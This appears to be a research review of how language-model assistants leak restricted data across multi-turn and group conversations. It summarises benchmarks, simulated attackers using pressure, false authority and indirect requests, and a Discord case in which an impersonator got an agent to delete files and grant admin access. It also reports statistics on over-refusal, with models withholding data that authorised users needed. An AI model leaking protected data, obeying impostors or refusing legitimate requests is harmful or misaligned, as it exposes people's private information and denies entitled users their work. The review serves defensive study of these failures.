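| Model | Protected items withheld | Needed items shared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.9% | 85.3% |
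| Kimi K2.5 | 99.4% | 71.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 99.3% | 89.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 88.5% | 53.7% |
| Apertus-70B | 57.8% | 82.4% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 46.3% | 78.1% |

GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.5 look equally safe, but Kimi withheld more than a quarter of what the other party legitimately needed. GPT-OSS-20B withheld almost half of it and still leaked restricted data. GLM-5.1 did well at both protecting restricted data and sharing what was needed, so a model can protect data without over-refusing. The benchmark's overall score is the average of the two columns, so SmolLM3-3B's 62 is not much better than the 50 a model would get by disclosing everything or nothing.

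Zheng and colleagues also compared these results with the models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions. Models with higher scores withheld more protected items (a correlation of 0.75), which is the opposite of what *CONVERSE* found. The most natural explanation is that capable models are good at following a written policy but worse at working out an unwritten one, especially when told to cooperate. The two studies can't confirm this, because they share no models and use different attackers and scoring.

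The scoring of *POLAR-Bench* also makes the models look better at protecting data than they are. A program searches the text for the protected values. This makes the results easy to reproduce, but it misses paraphrases and anything a requester infers from a "yes" or "no". The low score for yes-or-no questions must therefore come mostly from models that stated the protected value in their answers.

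Some leaks are even harder to find this way. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) tested eight leading models by telling them to protect a secret number while answering unrelated questions, then trying to recover the number from the answers. It reports extracting full US Social Security numbers from an agent that resembled a commercial product.

Only one of the five attacks in *POLAR-Bench*, the gradual one, takes the model's earlier replies into account. A result of over 99 per cent is good evidence that a model can apply a written policy under pressure, but it doesn't show that a determined person would fail to extract restricted data.

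### What a success rate over many turns means

For an attack over many turns, the success rate is normally the share of conversations in which the attacker succeeds at least once before the turns run out. In the notation for cumulative leakage, with a limit of $T$ turns, this is

$$\mathrm{ASR}(T) = \Pr(C_T \geq 1).$$

The rate can only rise with the turn limit $T$, so it means little unless $T$ is given. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example from work on breaking safety training, in which an attack with a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392 independent attempts. They argue that comparing such a figure with the success rate of a single attempt does not show which attack is better.

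The experiment by Jain and colleagues shows how the limit affects results with newer models. They had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attack one another in 21 scenarios, six of which concern leaks of private data. The attacker remembered every round, but the target started afresh each time, as if Mallory had opened a new chat. After one round, attacks had succeeded in 0 to 1 per cent of cases, depending on the target. By round 15, they had succeeded in 8 per cent of cases against Claude, 10 per cent against GPT-5.4 and 17 per cent against Gemini, and the rates were still rising when the experiment stopped.

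This growth alone doesn't show that the attackers learned anything, because a constant 1 per cent chance of success per round would give about 14 per cent after 15 rounds, which is close to Gemini's result. The comparison between attackers with a memory, who succeeded 13 times, and those without one, who never succeeded, does show that learning from replies matters.

The requester's success rate fell from 57 to 31 per cent when the target could also see the earlier rounds. A test that starts a new chat for every attempt may therefore overestimate the risk within one long conversation. However, requesters can start new chats, so a test limited to one conversation may miss what they can do that way.

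### A lower bound on what people can extract

If a simulated attacker extracts a fact, a better attacker could presumably extract it too. The simulated attacker's success rate is therefore a lower bound on what the best possible attacker could achieve under the same conditions, apart from sampling error and mistakes by the judge. A low rate is weaker evidence that the model protects restricted data than a high rate is that it leaks it, because the attacker may not have found the right approach.

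GPT-5.4 withheld 99.9 per cent of protected items in *POLAR-Bench*, but it did not always protect a password in a scenario used by Jain and colleagues. Three attacking models together obtained it in 6 of 60 cases, and Claude Opus 4.6, as the only attacker in a later run, obtained it in 14 of 60. As the target in the first run, Claude Opus 4.6 revealed the password in half of the 60 cases. In one of these, it refused a direct request, then included the password in a technical explanation.

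For each target, the three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best attacker found alone, but they also made three times as many attempts.

Defences can look much better than they are if researchers test them only against the attacks they had in mind. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) reports that one defence leaked 1.9 to 3.0 per cent of protected items under the attacks used to develop it and 43.8 to 75.6 per cent under new ones.

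Errors by the judge can break the lower bound or distort a comparison. If an attack really succeeds with probability $\alpha$, and the judge recognises a share $s$ of the successes but also counts a share $f$ of the failures as successes, the expected reported rate is

$$s\alpha + f(1 - \alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each have a true failure rate of 50 per cent, and a judge that classifies 80 per cent of each system's replies correctly. The reported failure rates could still be 46 and 60 per cent, for example if the judge has $s = 0.76$ and $f = 0.16$ on the first system and $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.3$ on the second.

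The judges in the main experiments seem more accurate than that. On the family history task, human checkers found that the auditor had raised no false alarms and had missed one leak for each attacker. Counting the missed leaks would raise the two attackers' success rates to 70 and 80 per cent. In *CONVERSE*, one of the researchers checked 80 privacy verdicts and found no errors. Replacing the judge, GPT-5, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered GPT-5's measured leak rate from 89 to 82 per cent and changed the other models' rates by less than five points.

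A company can't use these rates alone to estimate how many leaks to expect, because that also depends on how many of its requesters behave like the attacker. If one conversation in a thousand involves someone like that and 75 per cent of those attempts succeed, 0.075 per cent of all conversations leak restricted data this way, which could still be far too many for a database of medical records.

### Newer models

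The models in these experiments are no longer current. The hospital's model was Qwen 2.5 32B, a mid-sized open model from 2024. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 predate GPT-6 Astra, and the Claude models predate Claude Fable 5.1. Gupta and colleagues tested both newer models on ordinary workplace decisions, but without an attacker.

The newest results with an adaptive attacker come from *SwarmLeak* (Farajidizaji, Raina and colleagues, November 2026). GLM 5.2 posed as a colleague in a work chat and tried to obtain details such as a patient's name and record number. The target model could look these up but had an explicit policy against posting them. Across five target models, the share of runs with at least one leak ranged from 0 to 99.4 per cent, so the policy's effectiveness apparently depended heavily on the model.

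GLM 5.2, which was also a target, looked up protected data in 64 per cent of runs with a single attacker but disclosed any in only 0.6 per cent, or one run in 168. A model can therefore have restricted data in its input and use it for its work while almost never disclosing it.

One target never leaked in 336 runs, including those with several attackers. If the runs were independent, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 0.9 per cent, and it could be higher because the runs share only 24 scenarios. The attackers also weren't allowed to invent emergencies or claim authority beyond their role, as a real impostor could.

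## Experiments with several people who hold different rights

In most of the experiments so far, the model answered one person or one outside party. But companies also put assistants into team channels, where Alice, Bob and Mallory can all write to the same model although their access rights differ. This is harder because the model has to keep track of who is asking, and because all three can read any reply it posts in the channel.

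### One user slot for everyone

Chat models receive their input in a fixed format, with a slot for the developer's instructions, one for the assistant's replies and one for "the user". Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that the interfaces they tested had no separate slots for separate people. The application has to put everyone's messages into the same slot and mark in the text who wrote each one, for example by putting a name before it. The name is then ordinary text, which any other user can type too. Training normally uses the same format, so models get little training in telling users apart.

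*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants that were designed for one person but came to involve others. The errors in these studies include attributing a message to the wrong speaker, attaching one person's history to somebody else, and merging what several people said. In *VoxPrivacy*, a test of voice assistants covered by the review, an assistant could reveal one user's sensitive information when another user asked about it later in the same conversation. This is close to the case in which Alice gets a salary and then hands the chat to Mallory. Chen and colleagues counted 118 distinct risks across the studies and found that researchers had built or tested remedies for only 32.

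*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a test of an AI agent by real people on the chat platform Discord. A researcher who didn't own the agent changed their display name to the owner's. In the channel where they had already been talking, the agent detected the impersonation by checking the account's user ID. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. The agent had no record there of the earlier conversation or the attempted impersonation, and it complied with requests to shut down, delete files and hand over administrator access. This single case can't establish how often the trick works, but it shows that an agent can check identity properly in one chat and fail to do so in the next.

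The added effect of a false claim is harder to measure. *MemArena* (2026), a test of personal assistants with a memory, put claims such as "I am the owner of this device" before 73 questions that the assistant should have declined. The two small models in this experiment, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B, had the asker's real name in their prompt. Even without a false claim, they disclosed 94 to 99 per cent of the protected facts, so a false claim could hardly increase disclosure.

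### A gatekeeper for several people

The most extensive test of access rights with several people is part of Yang and colleagues' benchmark, Muses-Bench. The tested model controls access to one restricted resource, such as a salary database. It has instructions to give the full content to a list of named people and refuse everyone else. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, plays the staff, each with an invented job, temperament and attitude to security. In one example, an engineer asks about possible salary cuts while the HR director asks for total spending on salaries. The tested model reads all the messages together but answers each person separately, for up to ten rounds.

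In one of the four conditions, nobody attacks. In the other three, unauthorised people falsely claim authorisation, apply pressure or play a role. The researchers combined these conditions with three ways of marking who wrote each message. The 216 episodes work out at 18 for each of the 12 combinations.

Each model gets a privacy score, which is the percentage of unauthorised people to whom it grants nothing, and a utility score, which is the percentage of authorised people who get what they asked for. The table shows eight of the 26 models.

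| Model | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.6 | 73.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.2 | 94.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 81.7 | 69.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol almost never leaked, but it also failed to serve about 40 per cent of authorised people. In a real company, those people would probably get the data another way, perhaps with fewer safeguards. GLM-5.3 leaked slightly more but served 93 per cent of authorised people, so protecting the data doesn't require this much over-refusal. Claude Sonnet 5 leaked much less than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but also served fewer authorised people. The average of the two scores hardly changed (87.6 against 87.4), which looks more like a shift towards caution than an improvement in distinguishing authorised people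 from unauthorised ones.

GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 3 Mini all had utility scores between 60.1 and 61.2. Scores this close suggest that the models had trouble with the same scenarios, but the published averages aren't enough to confirm it.

Neither the type of attack nor the way of marking authors made much difference. With only 54 episodes per type of attack, the test could easily miss a difference of a few points, but false claims of authorisation clearly weren't the main reason for the leaks.

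### How realistic is the test?

The simulated staff have invented authority ranks, from 1 for an intern to 10 for a chief executive. Access doesn't depend on these ranks, because the model only has to check whether a name is on the access list. This makes the task easier than role-based access control, where the model would have to work out from Alice's role that she may see Bob's salary.

Ranks do matter in another part of the benchmark, in which people give the model conflicting instructions and it should follow the person with the highest rank. In one variant, the researchers gave the highest rank to the person with the most junior job title and told the models to ignore titles. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 70 to 64 per cent, apparently because it relied partly on the titles, while three other models did as well as before. If it also relied on titles when judging access rights,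 it might give a senior manager data that only HR may see, but the experiment didn't test this.

Human raters found the access-control cases fairly plausible, giving a sample of 30 an average score of 4.1 out of 5. Results were reasonably similar when GPT-4o mini played the staff instead of DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5.2's perfect privacy score fell to 96.5, but with about 70 episodes, the drop could be due to chance.

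A more serious problem is how the privacy score counts violations. It searches each reply for the protected values, so it misses paraphrases, but it also counts a reply as a violation if the model just says that it grants access. When Yang and colleagues counted only replies that contained a protected value, GPT-4o mini's violation rate fell by nearly half, from 3.3 to 1.8 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate barely changed, so nearly all of its counted violations contained a protected value.

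### Leaks in later rounds

Most models protected the data less well as the conversation went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 97 to 82 by the fifth round and then stayed there. The exceptions were GPT-5.2, which stayed at 100, and Gemini 3 Pro, which fell only from 99.9 to 99.0.

The paper describes the score both as a measure of the latest reply and as a measure of the whole interaction. If the score covers the whole interaction, it can only get worse with each round, but even then the same small risk in every round can't explain the fall. If Claude Sonnet 5 had leaked restricted data to 0.3 per cent of unauthorised people in every round, at most 3 per cent could have received it by round ten, and the actual figure was 8.9 per cent. Later rounds must have been riskier than the first, so a test that stopped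 after one round would have greatly understated the risk.

Yang and colleagues compared the first and last replies of five models in more detail, and utility rose in all five. The models seem to have become more willing to give out the data in general, but the gains in utility and losses of privacy differed widely between them. The share of authorised people who got the data from Gemini 3 Pro rose by 6.8 points, while the share of unauthorised people who got it rose by only 0.8 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which already served almost everyone entitled to the data, gained 2 points of utility and lost 21 points of privacy.

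In one conversation, Claude 3.5 Haiku first refused an unauthorised request. After the requester gave a pretext, the model revealed a confidential session ID while still stating that direct access to the vault was prohibited. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model applied the rule to the vault but not to the information in it. The smaller models that wrote "Access Denied" above a forbidden database query failed in much the same way.

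### Many people or many turns?

The leaks could result from the length of the conversation or from the number of people in it. To separate the two, Yang and colleagues reran the same episodes with only one person speaking, keeping the instructions, the attack and the limit of ten rounds. The table gives the scores for the group first and for the single requester second, counting only replies that contain a protected value.

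| Model | Final privacy | Change in privacy over the rounds | Final utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.3 / 89.6 | −20.2 / −6.6 | 97.4 / 100.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 / 68.1 | 0.0 / −28.2 | 60.3 / 99.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.2 / 94.0 | −0.2 / −6.0 | 55.1 / 63.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 96.9 / 88.5 | −2.6 / −10.6 | 89.6 / 98.8 |

With a single requester, privacy fell over the rounds in all four models, so several turns are enough to cause leaks even when there is nobody to confuse the requester with. Adding other people made Claude Sonnet 4.5 leak about twice as much, but made the other three models leak less.

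The most surprising result came from GPT-5.2, which never leaked in a group but disclosed protected values in 32 per cent of episodes when alone with an attacker. It also gave the data to nearly every authorised person who was alone, compared with 60 per cent in a group. In a group, it was apparently much more reluctant to give the data to anyone, so its perfect privacy score there doesn't reflect a stable ability to apply the list.

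Yang and colleagues think that the presence of authorised people reminds a model of the rule, while the presence of attackers makes it refuse too much. This is plausible, but the control removes all the other speakers at once, so it can't show which of them affected the results. The shorter input could also have contributed.

The same paper tests two remedies, a written policy and a request filter, but only on the task with conflicting instructions. The policy contained a verified register of everyone's identity, role and authority, and a procedure for resolving conflicts. It raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy by 7 points and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 6, while the changes for GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o mini could be due to chance. The filter let the model see only the requests from the people with the highest authority. It raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy by 15 points and lowered Qwen3-30B's by 5, though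 that drop could also be due to chance.

Yang and colleagues take these mixed results as a warning against relying on policy text or request filtering. The warning doesn't apply directly to access rights, because their filter removed instructions that could contain useful context for the task, whereas a filter for access rights would remove restricted data before it reached the model.

### When everyone reads the reply

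Because the model in Muses-Bench answers each person separately, it can give the HR director the figures and turn the engineer down. In a team channel there is only one reply. If $P_i$ is the set of data that person $i$ may see, a reply to a channel with $N$ people may contain only

$$P_1 \cap P_2 \cap \dots \cap P_N.$$

This set can only shrink as people join. Alice may see all three salaries, but Bob and Mallory may each see only their own. In a channel with all three, there is no salary that everyone may see, so the assistant can't even tell Bob what he himself earns. Alice's question about Bob's pay is legitimate, yet any correct answer in the channel is a leak to Mallory. Unless the assistant can send Alice a private message, it has to choose between a leak and over-refusal. (Software can apply the same rule earlier, by retrieving only what every participant may see.)

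*SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026) tests agents that can send both public and private messages. It counts a public message containing restricted information as a violation towards each participant who isn't allowed to have that information, but doesn't count a private message that leaves those participants out.

In *MuPPET*, Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues (2026) measured how much a group adds to the risk. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 562 workplace group chats for teams of 20. In each chat, an assistant speaks for one team member and has notes on that person's earlier conversations with individual colleagues. In one case, the notes include that Daniel has told some colleagues his health condition makes regular weekend shifts difficult. The chat ends with a colleague asking Daniel's assistant who can take the weekend shift. A good reply would say that weekdays suit Daniel better and leave out his health.

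For comparison, the researchers then gave the model the same chat but told it that only the last person to write would see its reply. Both versions included a note on who should not receive the sensitive information. Another model judged whether the reply stated or strongly implied that information.

| Model | Leaks, one-to-one | Leaks, group |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.9% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.2% | 26.7% |
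| Qwen3-14B | 41.0% | 63.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.7% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.1% | 59.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 60.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.6% | 70.4% |

Six of the seven models leaked more in the group, and the leak rate about doubled for the two strongest models. The percentages are consistent only with a sample of about 160 chats, not all 562, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance. The gaps for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-14B are too large to be chance.

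This comparison is well designed because the chat and the notes stay the same and only the audience changes. The group version is harder because the model has to match a list of names to the people in the channel. But a simple rule would have worked in every case, which is to leave out anything that someone in the channel isn't allowed to know. The models evidently didn't apply it reliably.

This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the controls in Muses-Bench, where three of four models leaked less in a group, because the two tests measure different things. In Muses-Bench, the model writes a separate reply to each person and the extra people are mostly a distraction or a reminder, whereas in Ruzzetti and colleagues' test the extra people see the reply. Ruzzetti and colleagues also score only one reply per chat, so their rates don't measure how leaks add up over a conversation.

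### Why the models leaked to the group

The strongest models leaked much less often when they had the note about who should not be told. GPT-5.5 leaked in 49 per cent of all the group chats without the note and in 27 per cent of a smaller sample with it. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 39 and 23 per cent. The smaller models leaked about as often with or without it. This fits the results of *POLAR-Bench* and *CONVERSE*, in which capable models did well with a written policy and badly with an unwritten norm.

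Ruzzetti and colleagues also tried general privacy instructions. The strictest version cut leaks from the two strongest models to about 9 per cent but made their replies less useful. The share of GPT-5.5's replies that used at least one relevant, harmless fact about the person fell from 82 to 66 per cent. PrivacyChecker, a procedure that makes the model reason about privacy in explicit steps, gave a better trade-off for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It cut leaks from 39 to 18 per cent and lowered usefulness by about one point. For Llama 3 8B, it cut leaks from 58 to 22 per cent, but usefulness fell from 67 to 50 per cent.

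To find out what went wrong, the researchers asked the models separate questions about 200 of the chats: who was in the conversation, who already had the sensitive information, whether a particular person should get it, and whether the whole group should. They attributed each leak to the easiest question that the model got wrong for the same chat.

Most leaks by the two Llama models occurred in chats where the model also failed to identify the participants, the most basic error about who is present. The strongest models rarely made this error. Their leaks mostly occurred alongside a wrong answer about the whole group, or no wrong answer at all. In the latter cases, the model could correctly answer that the group shouldn't have the information but disclosed it anyway. Better tracking of users would therefore help small models more than large ones. But these figures don't prove that the wrong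 answers led to the leaks, since both may have a common cause, such as a confusing conversation.

### Leaks that nobody asked for

The first version of *MAGPIE* (Juneja and colleagues, June 2025) tested group chats in which two to four AI agents worked on a joint task, such as dividing 200 computer chips between research teams. Each agent had private information and was told that it would lose points for revealing it. The agents talked for up to ten rounds, and every message went to the whole group.

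In what the paper calls passive collaboration, agents shared their public information and didn't ask about other agents' data. They still leaked private information in 16 per cent of cases with GPT-4o, 23 per cent with Mistral Large, 27 per cent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 29 per cent with Llama 3 70B. The detector only looked for exact values, so the true rates are probably higher. However, the setup partly encouraged these leaks. The instructions also told agents to feel free to ask questions and not to ignore those of others, and the tasks were designed to be difficult for an agent that withheld everything.

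Leaks rose to between 50 and 60 per cent when agents actively collaborated. The instructions offered agents extra points for extracting each other's numbers, so this setting is closer to the experiments with an attacker than to an ordinary team chat, although the paper describes it as non-adversarial.

The same study also tested each agent with a single direct question asking for a private value. GPT-4o revealed it in 6 per cent of cases and Llama 3 70B in 83 per cent. When the agents questioned each other in a group, both models leaked at a rate of 60 per cent, so the single question had understated GPT-4o's leakage in the group by a factor of ten.

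## What in a conversation causes the leak

In one of Yang and colleagues' conversations, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused an unauthorised request but later revealed a confidential session ID to the same requester, although neither the access rights nor the data had changed. Either something in the conversation changed the model's behaviour, or the model was always likely to fail if asked often enough.

There are at least five possible explanations, and they predict different experimental results:

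- The requester had more attempts. If that is all, the same questions should succeed equally often when the model sees each one without the earlier turns.
- The model's earlier replies steer its later ones. Changing only those replies should then change how often it leaks.
- The access rule loses influence as text piles up. Leaks should then increase with the amount of unrelated text after the rule, and decrease when the application repeats the rule.
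- The model goes by what the data looks like instead of by the rule. Changing only the type of data should then change the leak rate.
- The model writes out restricted data while reasoning, and the data spreads from there to the answer. Removing it from the reasoning should then prevent leaks.

Several of these explanations could be true at once. Most of the relevant experiments test only one or two of them, often on tasks without access rules.

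### The same questions with and without the history

*Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* keeps the number of attempts constant and varies how much of the conversation the model sees. The researchers tried to extract Enron employees' email addresses and phone numbers from three older models, GPT-J-6B and two sizes of Pythia, whose training data includes Enron's emails. In each ten-turn conversation, the first message contained the opening words of a real email, and the other nine were fixed phrases such as "Please call me at".

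The model saw all the earlier turns in the full-history conditions and only the current message in the cleared-history conditions. In half of the conditions, a search step added two Wikipedia passages, which contained none of the contact details. The table shows how many real contact details the model disclosed per conversation, not counting any that were already in its input.

| Model | Search step | Cleared history | Full history | Ratio |
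|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | On | 0.13 | 0.64 | 4.9 |
| Pythia-6.9B | On | 0.29 | 1.09 | 3.8 |
| Pythia-12B | On | 0.33 | 1.16 | 3.6 |
| GPT-J-6B | Off | 0.51 | 0.91 | 1.8 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Off | 1.68 | 1.77 | 1.05 |
| Pythia-12B | Off | 1.87 | 1.57 | 0.84 |

With the search step on, clearing the history cut disclosures by 72 to 79 per cent, even though the models received the same ten messages. Repetition alone therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the disclosures made with full history.

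The results without the search step are less clear. About 70 per cent of what Pythia-12B disclosed with cleared history came in the last few turns, mainly in response to two messages that mention Enron. A well-chosen question can evidently prompt disclosure without any history. The apparent benefit of full history for this model also depends on the counting rule, because addresses from the first message stay in the input and never count. Counting them raised the ratio from 0.84 to about 1.1.

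When the researchers kept only the most recent earlier turn, with the search step on, disclosures were still 104 to 125 per cent of the full-history level, so the effect of history doesn't come from a gradual build-up of text. It also doesn't depend on what the search step finds, since full history still multiplied disclosures by 3.6 to 4.8 when the researchers replaced the search results with random Wikipedia passages.

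One plausible reason is that the model continues in the style of the previous turn. If its last reply looked like an Enron email, the next one probably will too, whereas "Please call me at" is a weak cue for such an email when it follows two Wikipedia passages. This would support the second explanation, but the experiment removed the earlier questions together with the replies, so it can't show that the replies were responsible. A model could also guess addresses of the form first.last@enron.com from names in the history. Such guessing can't explain most of the effect, because the ratios were still 3.6 to 4.4 after the researchers excluded every address that the model could have built from visible words.

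We can't apply these ratios to a company assistant. The targets were training data, whereas Bob's salary is normally in the assistant's input, whether or not the application keeps the history. The models also had no training as chat assistants and no access rule that required them to refuse.

Conversation history can even protect data. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, attackers succeeded less often when the target could see the earlier rounds. That history was mostly failed attacks, while the history in *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* was email text. The content of the earlier turns may therefore matter more than their number.

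### When a better question is enough

A later request may succeed just because the requester words it better. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) gave models the records of three people and a rule that the logged-in user may see only their own. Apertus 70B, a Swiss open model, leaked another person's data in response to 4 per cent of direct requests and 95 per cent of certain indirect ones. An explicit warning against the indirect kind only reduced the latter rate to 88 per cent. Other models did much better, and Gemma 4 31B did not leak in response to either kind.

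Each of these requests was the first message in a new chat. If Mallory had tried the direct request first and the indirect one second, it would have looked as if the first request had helped the second succeed, even though the second would have worked just as well on its own. A simple control is to resend the successful message in a new chat. If it still works, the earlier conversation wasn't necessary for the leak.

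### The model's own replies

In *IHDec*, Liu, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether a model's earlier replies steer its later ones. They studied conversations in which the user's instructions conflict with the operator's, for example about which sentence should end each reply. The model followed the operator's instructions more often when they replaced its earlier replies with a neutral sentence, and most often when they replaced them with replies that GPT-4o had written without seeing the conflicting request.

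The neutral sentence also shortened the conversation, but that is unlikely to be the main reason it helped, because GPT-4o's replies were ordinary answers and worked even better. Liu, Jang and colleagues suggest that models copy patterns in their input, so replies in the user's preferred format encourage more replies in that format.

If access rights work the same way, a model that has just disclosed Bob's age should be more likely to disclose his salary, and a model that has just refused should be more likely to refuse again. The influence of earlier replies therefore can't by itself explain why a model switches from refusing to disclosing. There has to be an intermediate step, such as a partial answer or a harmless detail. A vague reply could be that step, especially since it also invites further questions.

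A much larger experiment gives indirect support. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split 600 instructions for tasks such as programming and arithmetic into pieces and gave them to 15 models one turn at a time. On average, the models performed 39 per cent worse than when they received the whole instruction at once. When they received all the pieces in a single message, they kept 95 per cent of their original performance, so splitting the instructions did little harm in itself.

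Laban and Hayashi attribute most of the loss to unreliability. The models' best attempts got only moderately worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled. The models tended to guess at missing details, and to propose a solution too early and then rely on it. They also gave too little weight to information from the middle of the conversation.

For two models, a final message repeated all the information. The table shows their scores on four of the tasks.

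| Model | All pieces in one message | Pieces over several turns | Several turns, then everything repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 |

Repeating all the necessary information in the latest message recovered only about half of the loss, so the models' remaining failures can't be due to the information being too far back. Something in the earlier conversation was still hurting their performance, probably their own wrong answers.

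These are failures to complete a task, not leaks, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) reports that even leading models still do worse over several turns. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) agrees that performance drops but attributes this to a misunderstanding between user and model, not a loss of ability. That explanation applies less well to access rights, because the application can state the whole rule at the start, so the model doesn't have to guess what the operator wants.

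### Do rules fade?

Some experiments suggest that instructions lose force over a conversation. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026), a small model was told to answer only in French and then received English messages over eight turns. It answered every message in French in 78 per cent of conversations. When the researchers increased the model's attention to the instruction, this rose to as much as 91 per cent, but each condition had only 32 conversations, so the difference could be due to chance.

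The effect was much larger in single long answers from an even smaller model, with half a billion parameters. Extra attention to the instruction raised the share of answers entirely in French from 31 to 94 per cent. Because this manipulation directly changes the instruction's influence, it is good evidence that too little attention can cause a model to break a rule. A larger model may not have the same weakness.

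*DIAL* (2026), which trains models to express a given concept in their replies, found a similar decline over ten turns. Including earlier turns in the training input reduced the decline. By turn ten, the method's overall score was 0.75 when trained without earlier turns and at least 1.33 when trained with them.

Other results suggest that more text alone does not make models worse at following rules. When nothing in the conversation conflicted with the operator's instructions, the three models that Liu, Jang and colleagues tested followed them about as well over several turns as in one. Llama 3.1 8B scored 66 per cent in both cases, and the two Qwen models did slightly better over several turns. These conversations were short, so performance could still decline in longer ones.

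Liu, Jang and colleagues also measured the influence of each part $R$ of the input, such as the operator's instructions or the user's messages. They removed that part and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the first word fragment of its reply:

$$I(R) = \mathrm{JSD}\big(P(\cdot \mid \text{whole input}) \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid \text{input without } R)\big).$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and increases as they differ more. Over several turns, the user's messages influenced the model on average at least as much as the operator's instructions did, even when the model obeyed the operator.

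Moving the operator's instructions to the end of the input didn't fix the model's failures, so the instructions' distance from the end can't be the whole explanation. The association between influence and rule-breaking may not be causal, because removing part of the input also changes its length and the position of the rest.

An application can also delete a rule when it shortens the conversation history. The system in *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) leaves out turns that seem irrelevant but stores standing instructions separately. Without that store, its score for following instructions fell from 8.18 to 1.95. The system may simply have left the instruction out of the model's input, in which case the drop is not evidence of fading.

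### Unrelated turns and the look of the data

*PrivDrift* (Maldonado Romero, 2026) tests whether changing the subject makes earlier information harder to retrieve. In each of 1,000 dialogues, a user mentions a phone number, an email address, a US social security number or a credit card number. After up to six unrelated turns, someone asks for the information. Each dialogue has three versions of this request: one neutral, one that gives a reason and one that applies pressure.

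A dialogue counted as leaking if at least one of the three requests worked. The rates were 38.7 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, 47.7 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B and 54.6 per cent for Qwen3-VL-235B. The number of unrelated turns had no reliable effect, and its association with leaks was between 0.07 and 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the longest dialogues averaged 568 words, which is very little for a modern model.

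The type of information mattered far more, with an association of 0.59 to 0.77. The table shows how often a single request succeeded.

| Information | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social security number | 0.1% | 1.1% | 6.0% |
| Credit card number | 0.0% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| Email address | 78.2% | 57.1% | 81.1% |
| Phone number | 70.9% | 46.1% | 57.2% |

These figures also help to test the first explanation. The three requests to GPT-OSS-120B succeeded 39, 41 and 33 per cent of the time. If they had been independent, at least one would have succeeded in 76 per cent of the dialogues, but the actual figure was 48 per cent. The formula for repeated attempts gives too high a figure here because the outcome depends so heavily on the type of information. Someone who can't get a card number with one of these three requests will rarely get it with another.

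The main weakness of *PrivDrift* is that the person asking may be the one who supplied the information. If Bob mentions his phone number and asks for it again six messages later, an assistant that repeats it is answering correctly. Maldonado Romero has shared chats in mind, where someone else might take over, but the dialogues include no access rule and nothing that identifies the requester. We therefore can't tell which replies are leaks and which are correct answers, and the refusals to give out card numbers may be over-refusals.

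The comparison between types of data is still useful because everything else about the dialogues is similar. Fazlija and colleagues likewise found that models protected salaries much better than departments under the same rule. But models don't protect every official number so well. Apertus disclosed Swiss social security numbers, among other data, in response to indirect requests.

How the data looks can explain which data leaks, but not why a model refuses at first and discloses later, because a salary looks the same in turn eight as in turn one. Appearance could explain the later disclosure only if the requester made the salary look different, for instance by asking for something that reveals it without sounding like a salary request.

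### Reasoning that contains the data

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) studied this reasoning in models acting as personal assistants, which had to decide whether to share details such as a user's age in a given situation. They told the models to use placeholders for private data in their reasoning, but seven of the eight reasoning models did so in about 1 per cent of cases or fewer, and the eighth did so in 5 per cent. Depending on the model, between 19 and 78 per cent of the reasoning texts contained private data.

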